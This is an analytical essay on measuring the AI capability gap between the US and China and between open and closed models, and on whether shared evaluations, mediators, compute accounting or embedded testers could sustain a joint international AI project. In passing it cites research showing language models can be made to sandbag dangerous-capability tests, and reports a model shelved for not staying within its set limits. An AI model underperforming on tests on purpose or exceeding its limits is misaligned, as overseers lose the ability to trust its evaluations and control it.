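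The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in April on nine sets of problems, two of which were not public. It concluded that V4 performed like GPT-5, which was released about eight months earlier. DeepSeek's own results suggested that V4 matched American models only two months old. The choice of tests explains much of the difference. V4 scored 97% on a mathematics competition on which GPT-5.5 scored 100%, but it scored 44% to GPT-5.5's 78% on CAISI's private test of translating software between programming languages. On CAISI's combined scale, GPT-5.5 would solve about 93% of the tasks that V4 had a 50% chance of solving.

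CAISI is part of the US Commerce Department, so it may have a reason to find American models ahead. But it chose its tests before it saw the results, and it reproduced one of DeepSeek's own scores to check that it was running the model properly. Epoch AI also reports evidence that open models do worse than closed models on private tests, perhaps because developers of open models train more heavily for the public tests.

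The British government's AI Security Institute examined only hacking skills. Its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found in July that Z.ai's GLM-5.2 matched a closed model four months older on short tasks and one nearly seven months older in simulated attacks on computer networks. Through most of 2025, open-weight models had lagged closed ones by 6 to 10 months.

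| Measurement | What it compares | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | best open and best closed models, many tests | 4 months, or 6 under the stricter rule |
| CAISI, May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro and leading US models, five fields | 8 months |
| UK AISI, July 2026 | leading open and closed models, hacking | 4–7 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | GLM-5.3 and leading closed models, hacking | 6–7 months |
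| Tom's Hardware, November 2026 | Chinese and Western models, a projection | up to 9 months |

Impressions of an AI model can change quickly, as they did with Moonshot's Kimi K3. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026) reports that K3 beat GPT-5.6 Sol, then OpenAI's best released model, on 19 of the 35 tests Moonshot published in July. K3 ranked third in the world on an index by the testing company Artificial Analysis, but by September newer models had pushed it down to ninth.

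K3 looked weaker in a joint test by the British and American institutes. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that K3 made 41 attempts to exploit flaws in the Chrome browser and never achieved the most serious kind of break-in. The most capable American models achieved it in 20 of 41 attempts on average. In a simulated attack on a company's network, K3 reached step 17 of 32 on average, while the best American models reached step 28.5. The institutes put a wide margin of error on K3's overall hacking score because it came from a single set of tests.

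A lag also depends on when analysts measure it. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) puts GLM-5.2 only 3.4 months behind on the Artificial Analysis index, but counts from the model's release date, when a new model is closest to its rivals. The stronger Claude Fable 5 was already out when GLM-5.2 was released.

### What developers keep inside

All these figures compare models developers have released. Whether a state leaves the project depends on what each state could build, including systems its developers have finished but not released. The public-internal gap is the difference in capability between a developer's released systems and its best internal system.

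In 2026 this gap was sometimes visible. In September Reuters reported that OpenAI had shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model did not reliably stay within the limits set for it in internal tests. In October OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts by another unreleased model. Epoch AI's data include a mathematical system from Google DeepMind that is marked "unreleased" and has no score on the index. In each case outsiders knew that the system existed, and sometimes what it had produced, but could not test it themselves.

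A developer can also release a weakened version of its model. In the joint test of K3, the institutes switched off safeguards that are active in the public versions of the American models. An ordinary user of those versions would have seen less hacking skill than the institutes did.

Nobody outside the companies can measure how many months their internal models are ahead of the ones they have released. OpenAI said on 7 August that it could not rule out that GPT-6 Astra had reached its highest level of hacking risk, and it began releasing the model on 3 September. So it knew about Astra's abilities at least 27 days before most of its customers could use them, and probably much longer.

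Epoch AI warns that withheld models may lead it to understate how far open models trail closed ones. This is likely if American companies withhold more than Chinese ones, as they may when they delay models for safety reasons. A secret Chinese programme would have the opposite effect, and observers cannot tell from released models whether either is happening.

National programmes differ from released models in other ways. A government could pool several companies' chips for a training run larger than any of them could manage alone. A country that has kept up through distillation might fall behind once it lost access to the leading models, so today's lag may not last. Tom's Hardware expects tighter controls on chips and distillation to widen China's lag from between three and six months to as much as nine, though this is a journalist's projection.

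Even a model's country of origin can be a matter of convention. Epoch AI credits Google DeepMind's models to both the United States and Britain in one table and to the United States alone in another. If those two countries belonged to a joint project and one left, each country's chances of succeeding alone would depend on which of them kept DeepMind's staff and methods.

### One model, several scores

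A state with access to a rival's best model would still be uncertain how capable the model is, because testers can get very different results from the same system. METR, an American research group, measures the length of the tasks that a model completes half the time, counted in the hours a skilled person would need. In June 2026 it estimated 11.3 hours, 71 hours or more than 270 hours for GPT-5.6 Sol, depending on how it analysed the results, and it did not regard any of these figures as robust. The highest is at least 24 times the lowest. At the doubling time of 89 days that METR had estimated in January, a 24-fold increase would take more than a year. The uncertainty about this one model was therefore larger than most estimates of the gap between the United States and China.

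Results can also depend on the software that testers put around a model. ARC Prize, a foundation that sets puzzles for AI systems, tested GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 on ARC-AGI-3, a set of game-like environments that people can solve. Astra scored 62.7% with the foundation's standard software and 99.9% with a version that used OpenAI's own features for managing the model's memory of a long task. The standard score is better for comparing developers, but the higher one may be closer to what OpenAI could achieve in practice.

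A government could easily compare its own system's best result, achieved with software its engineers had tuned for it, with a rival's result on standard software. If two states with equally capable systems both did this, each would think it was ahead. UK AISI notes that its own tests probably underestimate open models slightly, because it did not try specific techniques to get the best out of them. Using the same method for both sides would cancel some of these errors, but not those that affect one kind of model more than another.

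### What officials say about the gap

Officials rarely mention such uncertainty. In June 2025 David Sacks, then the White House adviser on AI, said China was perhaps three to six months behind. That September, after CAISI tested several DeepSeek models, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said American AI dominated and DeepSeek trailed far behind. Epoch AI's average of seven months fits neither claim well. Both men had policies to defend. Sacks was arguing against export rules that he thought would help Chinese companies win customers abroad, and Lutnick was presenting the tests as a success for the administration.

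Chinese claims can be just as selective. In October 2026, *China narrowing AI gap with US*, in the state-owned China Daily, put the gap at around 3%, the lowest on record. Mint's *DeepSeek narrows AI gap with US rivals to just 3%* traces the same figure to Bloomberg Intelligence, which compared scores of 81.1 and 83.4 on the LiveBench test. A 3% gap in scores does not show how many months behind China is, because that depends on how long the leaders took to gain the last two points. In November the best American and Chinese models scored 65 and 47 on the Artificial Analysis index, a gap of 28%.

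Many people in Washington seem to underrate the American lead. Qian asked several of them how large a lead over China would make the United States comfortable with slowing down, and none had a clear answer. She thinks they mistake China's plans and resources for achievements, much as Americans did with Japan's Fifth Generation project.

### From measurement errors to solo odds

In the two-member example, with fixed shares of 50 and a cost of 15 for going alone, a state gains by leaving if its solo odds exceed 65%. To see which errors could carry it past that point, one needs a link between a lead in months and the odds of winning. No one has measured this link, so the following one is only an illustration. Suppose that a member's present lead is also its expected lead at the finish, and that luck changes it by an amount that follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of s months. Then

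solo odds = the share of a standard bell curve that lies below (lead ÷ s).

| Size of luck (s) | Odds with a 4-month lead | Odds with an 8-month lead | Odds with a 12-month lead | Lead needed for 65% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 63% | 75% | 84% | 4.6 months |
| 24 months | 57% | 63% | 69% | 9.2 months |
| 48 months | 53% | 57% | 60% | 18.5 months |

If s is 12 months, the choice of test could decide whether a state leaves. A member would stay if it used Epoch AI's four-month figure for its lead, but leave if it used CAISI's eight months. If s is 24 months, it would stay whichever figure it used, though a small additional error on top of the eight months would be enough to make it leave. If luck plays a still larger part, no lag in the earlier table could justify leaving.

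The gap between public and internal systems could do more damage, because it can mislead both members at once. Suppose two members are level and each has six months of unreleased progress. If each compares its own best system with the other's released one, each will believe it is six months ahead. With s at 12 months, both put their odds at 69%. These add up to 138%, above the 130% limit, so no division of the benefits would satisfy both. A state would avoid this mistake if it remembered that its partner also had unreleased systems, even without seeing them.

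A member that is clearly behind is much harder to mislead into leaving. If it trailed by 14 months, the largest Chinese lag Epoch AI found, its true odds would be about 12% with s at 12 months. To believe they were 65%, it would have to misjudge the gap by more than 18 months. The choice between these measures of released models could not produce so large an error. A mistake about chips could not produce it alone either, unless the missing chips made up a large part of the partner's stock or the race lasted long enough for them to change its speed.

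The odds in the table depend as much on s as on the lead. With a lead of eight months, a government that lowered its estimate of s from 24 months to 12 would put its solo odds at 75% instead of 63% and leave, even if neither side's AI had changed. Tests of current models cannot determine s, because it depends on how much work remains and how many surprises lie ahead. Two governments could therefore agree that one of them led by eight months and still disagree about whether it would gain by leaving.

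## Could shared evaluations correct the beliefs?

Members of a joint AI project could agree on a shared evaluation, a capability test whose method and results more than one state can see and trust. They would then not have to estimate each other's capability from outside. A well-known argument from economics suggests that strong states would want to take such a test, even though governments guard their secrets, and that weak states could not then hide their weakness by refusing it.

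### Why silence can be informative

In 1981 the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom separately worked out what happens when sellers can prove the quality of their goods but do not have to. The seller with the best goods proves their quality, because buyers would otherwise pay only for average quality. Buyers then know that the remaining goods are worse, which gives the next-best seller a reason to provide proof too. This continues until only the seller with the worst goods offers no proof, and buyers infer that its goods are the worst.

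The renewal example shows how this would work in a joint project. One member's solo odds are either 70% (strong) or 40% (weak), and the others think there is a 30% chance that it is strong. Going alone reduces each side's payoff by 15, so staying together preserves 30 in total. Suppose the two sides split that 30 evenly, instead of one side making a single offer. A member known to be strong needs 55 to stay and also gets half of the 30, so it ends up with 70. A member known to be weak ends up with 40.

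If the member proves nothing, its odds are 0.3 × 70% + 0.7 × 40% = 49% on average, so the others offer 49. A strong member would refuse, since it can expect 55 alone. If a trusted test is available, a strong member takes it and gets 70. The others then conclude that any member that declines the test is weak and offer it 40, which it accepts. A voluntary test therefore removes the 30% risk of a break-up, as long as a weak member cannot pass it.

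### When strong members stay silent

The argument fails if a member loses too much by taking the test. Robert Verrecchia showed in *Discretionary Disclosure* (1983) that when providing proof harms the provider, only those with sufficiently good news provide it, so others can no longer infer the worst from silence. In the example, a strong member gains 15 by proving its strength instead of leaving. If the test revealed secrets worth more than 15, the member would leave without taking it.

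It also fails if some strong members have no proof to offer, a problem that Ronald Dye analysed in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information* (1985). A state's advantage might lie in a half-finished training method that no current test can measure. Suppose half of all strong members are in this position. Out of 100 possible members, 15 strong ones and 70 weak ones then stay silent, so a silent member has an 18% chance of being strong, and average odds of 45%. The others therefore offer 45, which weak members accept, but the strong ones without proof leave. The test cuts the risk of a break-up from 30% to 15%.

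A member may also benefit from hiding its strength, as in the earlier case of a method that partners could copy. If taking the test let partners copy the method, and this cut the member's odds to 50%, the member would get a share of 50. It could have had 55 by leaving without taking the test.

Even where the conditions hold, people may not draw the right conclusion when someone withholds information. Jin, Luca and Martin tested this in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (2021), a laboratory experiment in which one player could disclose a number or withhold it, and another had to guess it. Players often withheld low numbers, and the guessers guessed too high. Governments have more time and better advisers than the players did, but they may also have political reasons not to treat an ally's refusal to disclose as a sign that it has something to hide.

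### What a test would have to show

A score on a submitted model would be little help in predicting who would win a race. A state's odds of winning alone depend on its best internal system, the computing power it could gather and how fast it is improving. Suppose a test finds two members level, but one gains a month on the other every quarter. If the race has three years left, that member can expect to finish 12 months ahead. In the earlier illustration, where luck has a standard deviation of 12 months, its odds of winning would be 84%, compared with the 50% that the test alone would suggest.

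If the testers keep the problems secret and control the test, a system can hardly score well without the ability being tested. A low score is much weaker evidence that the ability is missing, because a member could submit an older model, leave out software the model needs to perform at its best, or train the model to do badly on purpose. *AI Sandbagging* (van der Weij et al., 2024) showed that language models can be made to underperform on tests of dangerous knowledge while still doing well on general tests.

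Whether shared evaluations help depends on which belief is wrong. If partners underrate a strong member, it can prove its strength with a high score. If a state overrates its own rank, its partners' high scores can reveal the mistake. But if a state suspects that a partner is hiding a better system, a low score cannot prove that the partner has nothing better. American analysts had the same trouble ruling out Soviet missiles.

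### Access that verifies and access that harms

To rule out a hidden system, inspectors would need access to a member's data centres, records and staff. Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman explain in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2020) why states seldom allow such access. An inspector must see enough to be sure that a state is complying, but what the inspector sees may also help an enemy. If verifying an agreement requires more access than the state can safely give, the two sides will not reach one, even though both would gain from it.

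Here is an example, with invented numbers, of how this could happen in a joint project. Suppose a member that secretly builds its own system gains 20 if its partners miss it and loses 30 if they catch it. The member no longer expects to gain from cheating once the chance of detection reaches 40%, because 0.6 × 20 = 0.4 × 30. If that chance equals the fraction of the member's programme that inspectors can see, they need to see at least 40% of the programme to deter cheating.

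Suppose the member would lose secrets worth 60 by opening its whole programme, and proportionately less by opening part of it. It expects 50 from staying and 35 from leaving, so it will accept a loss of at most 15, and will open no more than 25% of the programme. The partners need at least 40%, so no level of access is acceptable to both sides. If inspectors could learn the same facts while exposing half as much, the member would accept up to 50%, and any level between 40% and 50% would work.

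Coe and Vaynman find the trade-off in Iraq's weapons programmes after the 1991 Gulf War, in the great powers' competition between the world wars and in the Cold War. By their count, these cases make up almost 40% of the world's arming over two centuries. In all three cases, adversaries feared attack. Partners in a joint project would fear attack less but have more reason to fear copying. An inspector who understands a training method could take that knowledge home, whereas seeing where a missile is does not enable an inspector to build one.

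Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025), in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, apply similar reasoning to AI. They warn that tests for chemical, biological or nuclear capabilities could leak information about the weapons themselves. Cooperation could also help a rival catch up or let it plant hidden flaws in shared software. They conclude that research on verification and common protocols may be safer to share. This complicates a joint project because some of the tests that would reveal most about military capability are among the riskiest to run together.

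States have sometimes limited what an inspection exposes. Bucknall and colleagues describe the Open Skies Treaty, under which members flew unarmed surveillance aircraft over each other's territory. The sensors had a fixed resolution, and the observed country could inspect the aircraft before the flight or supply its own. Similarly, in an AI test, the member that owns the system could examine the testers' equipment and run the test on its own machines, and both sides could agree in advance how detailed the results would be.

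### Disclosure with conditions attached

A strong member can protect itself by revealing its strength only to partners that have already promised how they will respond. *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure* (DiGiovanni and Clifton, 2023) studies this idea with players who can make commitments that depend on each other's commitments, including commitments to disclose private information. It proves that, under certain conditions, such players can reach an efficient outcome without a mediator.

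In a joint project, a member with a method that others could copy might disclose it on condition that the partners give that member a share of 70 and do not use the method themselves. The partners would then learn everything, but only after binding themselves to these terms. This would directly address the problem that a member can benefit from hiding its strength. But DiGiovanni and Clifton have in mind computer programs that can read one another's commitments, and a sovereign government has no comparable way to show that it is committed.

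A third party could hold each member's sealed results and open them only when every member had submitted some. This would stop a state from learning its partners' results while withholding its own, but each state could still use what it learned.

### A mediator that keeps secrets

A mediator can help without giving any member the data. *Mediation and Peace* (Hörner, Morelli and Squintani, 2015) models two sides that each privately tell a mediator how strong they are. The mediator cannot check these claims or enforce its recommendations. The paper finds that the mediator can still do as well as an arbitrator with binding powers, if its recommendations do not always reveal to a strong side that its opponent is weak.

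The idea carries over to the example of the secret training method. Each member has the method half the time, and a member with it beats one without it 90% of the time. A mediator could use these rules:

| Members that claim to have the method | What the mediator recommends |
|---|---|
| Neither | an even split |
| One | 75 for that member and 25 for the other in 88% of cases, an even split in 12% |
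| Both | an even split in 20% of cases, otherwise nothing, and the project ends |

A member with the method that hears "split evenly" cannot tell whether its partner has the method too. It should put the chance that its partner does at 20 ÷ (20 + 12) = 62.5%. Leaving is then worth 0.625 × 35 + 0.375 × 75 = 50, no more than the share on offer, so the member can accept the split. A member without the method expects 39 whether it tells the truth or lies, so it has no reason to lie.

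The project breaks up 20% of the time with this mediator, compared with 75% under fixed equal shares. Most of the improvement comes from varying the shares with strength. Confidentiality adds little in this example, because a mediator could hold the break-up rate to about 23% even if the recommendations always revealed who had the method.

The arrangement is weakest when two members both claim to be strong. The mediator has to let most of these projects fail, because otherwise every member would claim to have the method. But once the mediator declines to recommend anything, both members can work out that they are evenly matched and would do better to split the benefits. If members expected the mediator to relent at that point, weak ones would start to lie about having the method.

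A trusted test would remove this problem, since the mediator would no longer depend on what members told it. The mediator could always recommend an even split for two strong members, and no pair would break up. The mediator would see the test results, and each member would see only its recommended share. The members would still have to find a body that they all trusted with their most valuable secrets.

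### Counting compute and placing testers inside

Two other proposals cover facts that testing a submitted model would miss. One, compute accounting, would track where chips are and what they do. Yonadav Shavit's *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (2023) proposes that chips occasionally save a snapshot of the model they hold in memory. The developer would keep records of each training run, and inspectors would later check that the snapshots matched the records. Inspectors would also follow chips from the factory so that nobody could collect a large untracked stock.

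Inspectors would learn how much computing each training run used, but they could tell the other members only whether all the computing was accounted for. This could expose a secret training run without revealing the method behind it, though members would learn little about how good the resulting model was.

It would also miss chips that the inspectors did not know about. The Straits Times' *China’s Xi plays long game on US chip retaliation after Nvidia saga* cites a forecast by the Institute for Progress, a think tank in Washington. Before the latest American restrictions, the institute expected nearly a third of China's advanced computing power to come from rented data centres abroad by the end of 2027, and another 7% from smuggled chips. If the forecast is right, an inspector who counted only the chips that China had made or legally imported would miss nearly 40% of that computing power.

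*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) proposes addressing such gaps by combining six largely independent methods, from security features inside chips to whistleblower programmes. A cheat would have to defeat all of them. But many of the technologies do not exist yet or are untested against a determined opponent.

Testers who work inside a developer could see things that compute accounting does not reveal, including unreleased models and the speed of research. This is the most direct remedy for the gap between a developer's public and internal capabilities, and it resembles the outside tracking that Fudenberg and Koh suggest for detecting a hidden head start. Although the testers would see nearly everything, partner governments would learn only what the testers were free to report.

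Under this arrangement, the trade-off that Coe and Vaynman describe remains, but it involves only a few people. Testers who learn a training method will still know it when they go home, and the other members would have a strong reason to recruit them. A government could insist on testers from its own country, but then its partners might not believe them.

### What governments have tested together

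The International Network of AI Safety Institutes, a group of government-backed testing bodies, has done the most joint work. It first met in November 2024, with members from Australia, Britain, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea and the United States. Its first exercise tested Meta's open-weight model Llama 3.1 405B on its academic knowledge, its tendency to invent facts and its use of several languages.

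The network's *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* describes a second exercise, which tested the safeguards of two open-weight models in ten languages with more than 6,000 newly translated prompts. The safeguards were stronger in some languages than in others. The people and AI models marking the answers sometimes disagreed, and the human markers needed clearer instructions.

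A third exercise tested AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own) for fraud, leaks of sensitive information and hacking. The organisers focused more on problems of method than on how well the models did.

These exercises are weak evidence of whether two governments would agree on a rival's strength. The teams mostly tested different languages or tasks, so their results can't be turned into a simple rate of agreement between countries. All the teams had the same access to the models, and none had a national stake in the score. The disagreement over marking is still a warning, because it arose even among friendly institutes working on released models.

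The joint British and American test of Kimi K3 came closer to comparing national capability, because it measured a leading Chinese model against American ones. But it covered only one skill, and only in released models. China also took no part in it, so the Chinese government had no more reason to trust the result than the US government would have to trust a Chinese test of GPT-6 Astra.

### Embedded evaluators and the US–China dialogue

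In September 2026, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, used *We Must Pace the Frontier* to call for outside evaluators to work inside AI developers, and committed his company to accepting them. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, promised that month to match the commitment, according to ANI's *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development*.

Such evaluators could reduce uncertainty about the two companies' hidden AI capabilities. But both companies are American, and their pledges give no foreign government a right to the findings. If the US government learned more from the evaluators than its partners did, the pledges could even widen the gap in knowledge between members of a joint project.

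The other announcement came from the American and Chinese governments. According to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI, to maintain close communication* (2026), they held their first AI dialogue under their trade consultations in September. Bucknall and colleagues note that officials had held a separate AI dialogue in Geneva in May 2024. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the White House expected the new dialogue to meet by November.

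According to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on 10 November that he expected the two countries to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release. He also said they had agreed to set up a direct channel for warning each other of serious incidents. Exchanging practices could give both countries the same test, but neither would have to show the other its results.

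In late November it was still unclear whether the dialogue had met its deadline. UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, a Taiwanese news report, gives 27 November as the date of the next round. Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), an opinion article published on 24 November, still described the meeting as set for that month. Neither establishes that it took place. The Caixin article proposes that the two governments next discuss what developers must do before they release a system. This is a safety question, and discussing it would not require either side to reveal how advanced its AI was.

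President Trump and President Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* points out that no written statement from the talks included this agreement. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* says that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance.

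In the same interview, Bessent said China's effort to build its own chips was "probably many years behind" (The Straits Times, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). He may be right, but nothing the two governments have announced would test the claim. The dialogue, the company pledges and the institutes' exercises all deal with the safety of AI systems or ways of testing them, and none was set up to compare what two countries could each build alone.

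A dialogue about safety could still help prepare for such a comparison. Before the United States and the Soviet Union agreed on how to verify limits on nuclear tests, they carried out the Joint Verification Experiment of 1988, in which each measured an explosion at the other's test site. The experiment showed, to both sides' satisfaction, that the instruments worked. In an AI equivalent, two governments might separately test the same open-weight model and compare their scores, which would show how far their methods agreed without exposing any secrets.

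### Tying shares to results

If members did obtain trusted results, those results could break up a project with fixed shares, so the charter would need to say in advance how shares would change. Suppose that two members start with 50 each and agree, before anyone is tested, that shares will move part of the way towards the measured odds:

a member's share = 50 + f × (its measured odds − 50).

The fraction f is 0 if shares are fixed and 1 if they follow the odds completely. The leader stays as long as its share is at least its odds minus the 15 it would lose by going alone.

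| Fraction f | Leader's share if its odds are 80% | Highest odds at which the leader stays |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | 65% |
| 0.25 | 57.5 | 70% |
| 0.5 | 65 | 80% |
| 0.7 | 71 | 100% |

If shares move only 70% of the way toward matching the odds, the leader never gains by leaving, and the weaker member keeps more than it would under full adjustment. A cautious government that did not yet know whether it was ahead might prefer partial adjustment because it limits how much it could lose.

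The measurement can also be rough, because with full adjustment both members stay as long as the measured odds are within 15 points of the truth. If the members are nearly level and luck is set at 12 months, that allows an error of about 4.6 months in the lead. Epoch AI's main estimate of how far Chinese or open models trail differed from CAISI's by four months, so a disagreement of that size might not end the project.

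But the rule would reward members for looking strong. At an f of 0.7, a member that raised its measured odds by 10 points would gain 7, so it would be willing to spend up to 7 on private data centres or on training for the test. Its partner would have the same incentive. If both spent the money, the rule would have created a small race within the project, and their efforts would cancel out.

It would not keep results confidential either, because anyone who knew the formula could work out a member's odds from its share. Evaluators could hide a member's methods this way but not its lead. If the project later broke up, knowing who was ahead might make the race that followed more dangerous. Rounding the shares into a few broad bands would hide more but make the division less accurate.

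The rule also cannot solve the commitment problem. In the example where one member hosts the data centres, no value of f gives the host the 75 it will need after the first phase and also gives its partner the 35 that the partner can get by leaving now. The project would still need one of the remedies described earlier.

The members could find it hard to agree on f if any of them already had an idea of the result. A state that thought it was ahead would ask for a high fraction and one that feared it was behind would ask for a low one, so their demands would reveal some of what the test was meant to measure. The members would probably find it easiest to settle the formula when they founded the project, before their programmes had diverged.

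Finally, leaders have to believe the result. If the test puts a member's odds at 50%, that member gets a share of 50 whatever the value of f. But its leaders might still think their odds are 70%, much as the US Air Force went on disputing the missile estimates despite the satellite photographs, and in that case they leave anyway. To persuade them, evaluators might have to show them exactly why their partners were as strong as the test indicated, and the partners might refuse to reveal that much.
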